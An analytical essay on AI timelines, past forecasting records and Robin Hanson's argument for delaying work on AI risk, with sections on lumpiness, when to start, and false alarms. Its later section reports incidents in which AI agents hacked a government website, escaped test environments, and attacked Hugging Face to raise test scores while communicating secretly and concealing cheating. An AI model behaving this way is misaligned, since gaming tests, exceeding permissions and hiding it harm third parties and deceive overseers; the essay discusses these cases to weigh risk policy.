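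GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, has a similar problem, because an AI that can do a well-described task can't necessarily do the job it came from. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it shortly after its release, but AI's effect on the economy remained muted.

Wiblin also describes experiments in which AI systems manage a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, while people do all the physical work. The systems still struggle, which is some evidence that AI isn't yet ready for the earliest way of controlling production, in which it tells human workers what to do.

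But Cotra and Kokotajlo argue that AI that can program will speed up AI research, and that this research will lead to systems that can learn to weld, not that the ability to program itself implies the ability to weld. AI's progress in software is quite good evidence that it will speed up research, although researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and AI's judgement is improving more slowly than its programming.

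It's also hard to say how much AI speeds up programming now. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes a simple way to predict when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, which is to subtract one from the current speed-up and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current speed-up is 2, so his remainder is 1. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while staff at Anthropic estimated 4. Using 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the forecast by 4.6 doublings, and using 4 would bring it forward by 1.6. If each doubling took six months, the dates based on 1.04 and 4 would be about three years apart.

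### How past forecasts did

People have been predicting human-level AI too early for at least sixty years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those two forecasts haven't failed yet, and they seem much less strange now than they once did.

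Self-driving cars were late too. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years, but Waymo took eight to open its service to the public. Predictions of mass use were much further off. In 2019 Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo, the leader, now has about 4,000 cars.

Sceptics and cautious forecasters have also been badly wrong. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task became 13 years earlier. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy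 called AI agents "slop" and thought they were about a decade from working properly. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Cotra's own record fits neither pattern neatly. Her 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and her dates have since moved much earlier. When she scored her forecasts for 2025, she found she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark but far too little revenue. She had predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion (though the starting figure may have been too low). For the end of 2026, she predicted $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion.

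The revenue is some evidence against the view that AI will spread slowly, but it comes from software that anybody with a computer can use. Most of the recent forecasts that proved too cautious were about what AI does on a computer, while some forecasts about self-driving vehicles, which have to work in the physical world, proved too bold. Humanoid robots are a partial exception, since their sales have exceeded at least one prominent forecast, but few of them do factory work. This record is consistent with AI research being automated early and production much later, which is roughly what Lee expects.

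In April 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic used models that gave medians of 2027 or 2028 for AI able to do the work of the best programmers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reports that three professional forecasters, using one of the same methods, put it at 2032. In May 2025, updated models gave later dates, 2029 and 2030, with ranges extending to the second half of the century.

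The AI Futures Project then graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In spring 2026 it moved its dates earlier again because AI had improved at programming faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had also estimated that AI must be able to complete tasks that take a human three years before it can take over coding. He lowered this to one year because one new model impressed him so much.

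If everything in the scenario happened at 65 per cent of the original speed, counting from its publication in April 2025, people would lose their last plausible chance of control in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. Factories would be making a million robots a month by about the end of 2030 instead of 2028. But not every part of the scenario will slow equally. The 65 per cent figure is based mostly on measurements of AI companies and their models, and the predictions about robot factories can't be checked yet.

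## Is it too early to work on the risk?

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee make conflicting predictions about when machines will run production, and people have to decide what to do before they know the answer. Robin Hanson advises waiting to do most kinds of work on AI risk. His argument is good against trying to solve the problems of machines that nobody can describe yet, but much weaker against studying the AI systems that companies already have.

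### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson thinks people should deal with most problems as they appear, and that anyone who wants to start much earlier has to show why this problem is an exception. He gives several reasons:

- **People will know more later.** In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said nobody yet knew how advanced AI would work, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it.
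- **They will have more to spend.** In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he points out that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, a dollar becomes about $11 in 50 years. (In ten years it becomes only $1.63, so this reason is much weaker if the danger is close.)
- **Useful safety work needs a concrete design.** Engineers do plan for failures that have never happened. Before building a nuclear plant, they ask what would happen if each pipe burst or each strut broke. But they can do this only because they have the plans in front of them.
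- **Trouble will show itself in time.** Each car crash is small and local, so engineers could learn about crashes from real ones. Hanson expects most problems with AI to be like this.

He asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. Founding a research field on either would have been silly, because a field is useful only if people build it shortly before they need it.

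Hanson wanted some people to work on AI risk, because somebody has to keep asking whether it's time to start, and they need to know the subject well enough to answer. He thought a dozen people might be enough, or perhaps 100. He was more bothered that AI took up so much of the attention of the few people who think seriously about the future.

The comparison with the year 1000 assumes that advanced AI is very far away. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima. He assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1940 he pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead. The German project had many other problems, so it's easy to overstate the effect of this secrecy, but Szilard's early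 precautions were sensible and may have helped.

Whether 2026 is more like 1933 or the year 1000 depends mostly on when advanced AI arrives. Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's interviewers, thought Hanson's longer timelines explained a lot of his disagreement with people who worry about AI.

### Why lumpiness matters so much

The rest of the disagreement is largely about lumpiness, or how far progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

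Eliezer Yudkowsky took the extreme view that a single AI system might improve so suddenly that it overpowered everyone else before they could respond, a scenario known as "foom". If that could happen in any year, people would have to start preparing now. Hanson accepts this reasoning but thinks the scenario is unlikely.

Suppose advanced AI is 200 years away on average and depends on a single breakthrough, which has the same 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within ten years is

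1 − (199/200)^10 ≈ 4.9%

Now suppose advanced AI needs several breakthroughs, one after another, but the average total wait is still 200 years:

| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait for each | Chance of all within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 4.9% |
| 2 | 100 years | 0.5% |
| 4 | 50 years | 0.006% |
| 10 | 20 years | About 1 in 6 billion |

Two people can agree that AI is 200 years away on average and still disagree about whether to worry this decade. If progress is smooth and AI is 200 years away, give or take 20, the chance of it arriving within ten years is close to zero.

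But the table assumes that no breakthroughs have happened yet. If AI needs four and researchers have made three, the last has about an 18 per cent chance of coming within ten years. Hanson says we can roughly tell that we aren't close, and that if it took decades to get halfway, the other half is unlikely to take five years. That follows only if progress keeps roughly the same pace and someone can recognise the halfway point.

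A person can also be unsure which forecaster to believe. Someone who thinks Hanson is probably right, but gives a one-in-ten weight to Cotra's forecast of at least an even chance of self-sufficient AI by 2036, should put the chance at 5 per cent or more. That is as high as in the single-breakthrough case, but it doesn't assume that progress is lumpy.

Hanson has evidence that progress is usually smooth. Academic citations are one measure, since the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every field. Locomotives improved through many small advances. Hanson also cites an analysis of AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, which found that its ability was on trend for the computing it used, even though it looked like a sudden jump. He would change his mind if shown that a better design can make an AI system 10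 or 100 times better than its rivals, rather than 10 per cent better.

The AlphaGo example is less reassuring than he suggests, because if ability increases with computing power, a company can jump ahead by buying a lot more of it.

Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. Hanson's own account of human evolution is that our ancestors became modestly better than other apes at watching, copying and communicating. At some point they passed a threshold that let them accumulate culture, and humans took over the planet without any great change in the structure of their brains. AI could similarly improve a little each year and pass a threshold that mattered much more than the years before it. (The human takeover still took many thousands of years, and whole populations took part, so it isn't a close match for one machine overpowering everyone.)

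### When to start

A reasonable rule is to start preparing when the expected benefit of starting now is greater than what we would give up to do so. That benefit is the chance that the danger arrives within the time needed to prepare, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent.

Roughly 1,100 people work full time on AI safety. If each costs $300,000 a year, ten years of their work costs $3.3 billion. With a 5 per cent chance of danger in that time, the work is worth paying for if it would avert a loss of more than $66 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Helene did. With the 0.006 per cent chance from the table, the work would have to avert a loss of about $55 trillion, or roughly half of what the world produces in a year.

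*Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jobs and inequality, arguing that people should plan for AI as they would for a hurricane that may or may not hit their city.

One can make the same calculation with lives. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* (2026) begins with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. If they cost $500 and save one life for every 5,000 cars, buyers are paying $2.5 million per life. At that price, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $2,500 a person, or around $850 billion for the United States. The essay uses a framework by the economist Chad Jones and concludes that society should spend far more on AI safety than it does. Jones is now on leave at Anthropic but wrote the underlying papers before he went there.

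Nobody knows how much a given amount of safety work reduces the risk, which weakens all such calculations. They can also justify almost anything if the possible loss is big enough. Hanson objects to people using tiny chances of disaster to justify large cuts in AI progress, because he says they assume the world would get the same progress later. He thinks progress is more fragile than that and cites nuclear power, where he says fear led to rules that kept it from reaching most of its potential.

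This objection is much stronger against halting AI development than against paying researchers. Stopping AI for ten years could cost trillions of dollars in lost medicines and other products, so justifying it would take a higher chance of danger or a much more effective halt. The rule can easily favour starting research now and leaving a pause until later.

If people could count on ten years' notice and needed only five to prepare, they could safely wait. Hanson suggested a system to track how close AI was, so that people would know when to start. That would be valuable, but forecasters didn't foresee AI's success at the mathematics olympiad, which is a reason to doubt that people would get ten years' notice.

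The political scientist Andy Hall makes a more specific proposal about jobs in an article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). He argues that a real backlash against AI will come if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Before that happens, he wants AI companies to measure what is happening and good policies to be ready, because he expects bad populist ones to win otherwise. A tracking system for loss of control would need the same preparation, because a warning doesn't help much if nobody has worked out how to respond.

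### Preparation that takes years

Money can speed up some preparation, but not all of it. A doctorate takes about five years, and new researchers need experienced ones to learn from. The United Nations called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, but it didn't take effect until 1970. Governments have barely started on anything similar for AI. Before a summit in India in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he didn't expect it to produce treaties, though he hoped it would help countries coordinate informally.

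The ozone treaty is a useful test of Hanson's argument for waiting until trouble is visible. Governments agreed to the treaty only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and they could act that quickly because people had already done the slow work. Chemists had been studying the problem for more than a decade, and governments had signed a framework agreement in Vienna two months before the report appeared.

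Some choices are also hard to undo. When a company publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't recall the model if it later proves dangerous. Even small design decisions can last for decades. The 1982 email standard had no way to verify who sent a message, and engineers have been adding protections against forged senders ever since.

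Early safety work has had some influence on AI designs. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about long-term risks, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips looked better. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this method to make ChatGPT more helpful and less offensive. (It also made the product much more popular, so some safety researchers regret how much it sped up the industry.)

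Yudkowsky's institute spent many years on more abstract questions, such as how an ideal reasoner should make decisions. That work has had little effect on how companies build today's language models. In 2024 the institute said it would focus on policy and public communication.

This record supports Hanson in one respect. Work done about five years before ChatGPT, on systems that existed at the time, turned out to be useful, while most of the abstract work done much earlier hasn't so far. But researchers in 2017 didn't know that ChatGPT was five years away, and they would have started too late if they had waited for proof that it was time.

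People who act early can also prepare for the wrong danger. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that measures against one kind of disaster can make another worse. For example, allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the most powerful models would make it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but it could also make it easier for a small group to take power. This is a good reason to move more slowly on laws that are hard to repeal than on research.

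### Hanson's tests in 2026

After ChatGPT's release, Hanson wrote that he would rather work harder on controlling AI once people could see concrete, serious control problems. They can see some now. *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many are probably minor, but in one case a model hacked an Australian government website.

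In 2019 Hanson already thought it was a fine time to work on current problems, such as hackers and deepfakes. Agents that break out of their test environments are now a current problem too. Researchers have the concrete designs that Hanson said they needed, so they can read the agents' logs, rerun the tests and try to prevent the same behaviour in the next model.

The incidents also bear on his 2022 example of an AI system that does the scheduling for a taxi firm. He claimed that if it stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. But nobody noticed at first when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 to get better test scores. An AI system that appears to do its job well by cheating can be much harder to catch than one that does its job badly.

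He also argued that he had little to fear from other people losing control of their AI systems, as long as they had enough liability insurance to pay for any harm. Insurance might have worked for Hugging Face, but it wouldn't work for a disaster that cost more than insurers could pay or killed the people owed compensation.

Hanson's claim that no AI system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup" has held up better. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but they did so to get test scores and didn't try to take lasting control of a company or an army. They also all came from one developer, so the attack doesn't show that systems built by rivals would cooperate against people. No single system has suddenly become more powerful than everyone else, as people who expected "foom" predicted, and machines still can't sustain themselves.

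Some critics accept the facts of these incidents but think people are drawing the wrong lesson from them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime sceptics of environmental doom, agrees that the agents communicated secretly, broke instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating. It finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and have more familiar remedies than people expect. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu thinks companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He still calls it obvious that current models do things that conflict with human objectives, though he asks whose objectives those are. These critics reject much of Yudkowsky's picture, but they give no reason to delay work on the failures.

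Another of Hanson's tests was expert opinion. He said in 2019 that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there. In late 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had maybe a year left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang has a commercial interest in AI, but Hinton has worked on it for about half a century and has left Google. Many other experts still expect AGI to take decades, so the result is mixed, but Hanson could no longer say that experienced researchers all think it is far away.

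In a post quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether he would have agreed in 2006, when he was a sceptic, that the news of late 2026 looked like the start of an AI singularity. He says he absolutely would have. This test is a good way to avoid raising the standard each time AI meets it, although it would work better if he had written the standard down in 2006. He is also talking mainly about mathematics, where he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, but he still does physical chores such as unloading the dishwasher himself.

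### The cost of false alarms

Hanson compares AI to space colonisation. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that now is the time to settle space, and people have learned to ignore them, so he expects the public to be slow to believe it if the right time ever comes. He thinks the same could happen with AI, especially since 100 careful experts can't control what 100,000 excited fans say.

Some predictions of catastrophe have been wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari rightly adds that someone who is overconfident and repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, but a listener who can't check the argument will reasonably trust such a person less.

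The best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from studies of storm warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on whether people left for the second.

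So false alarms probably do some harm, but people don't simply stop listening. AI warnings differ from both cases because they concern something that has never happened, and because governments and companies have to do most of the responding. American concern about AI ending humanity fell in 2024 and then recovered, which one wouldn't expect if the earlier warnings had made people stop listening.

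How people phrase a warning matters too. Hanson says an engineer loses credibility if she warns that a pipe will break soon and it doesn't, but not if she warned only that it could break. An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn also suggests that phrasing matters. Participants had to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but telling participants the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

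Hinton has warned of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. His remark that Congress has maybe a year left to act is a riskier warning because it includes a deadline. If Congress does nothing and the world looks normal at the end of 2027, many people will call it a false alarm. But he was talking about the last chance to act, not the date of a catastrophe, so nobody will be able to tell by then whether he was wrong.

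But staying quiet also has a drawback, which Hanson illustrates with computer security specialists, his example of experts who warn people well. He says they speak cautiously, add the right caveats and are roughly right. Most firms listen politely but ignore the warnings because they have more urgent business, so the security problems continue.

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The American government decided to vaccinate the whole country. By December it had vaccinated more than 40 million people, but it stopped that month because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis in a small number of them. The pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single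 decision, not for taking the threat seriously. Officials could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the flu spread.
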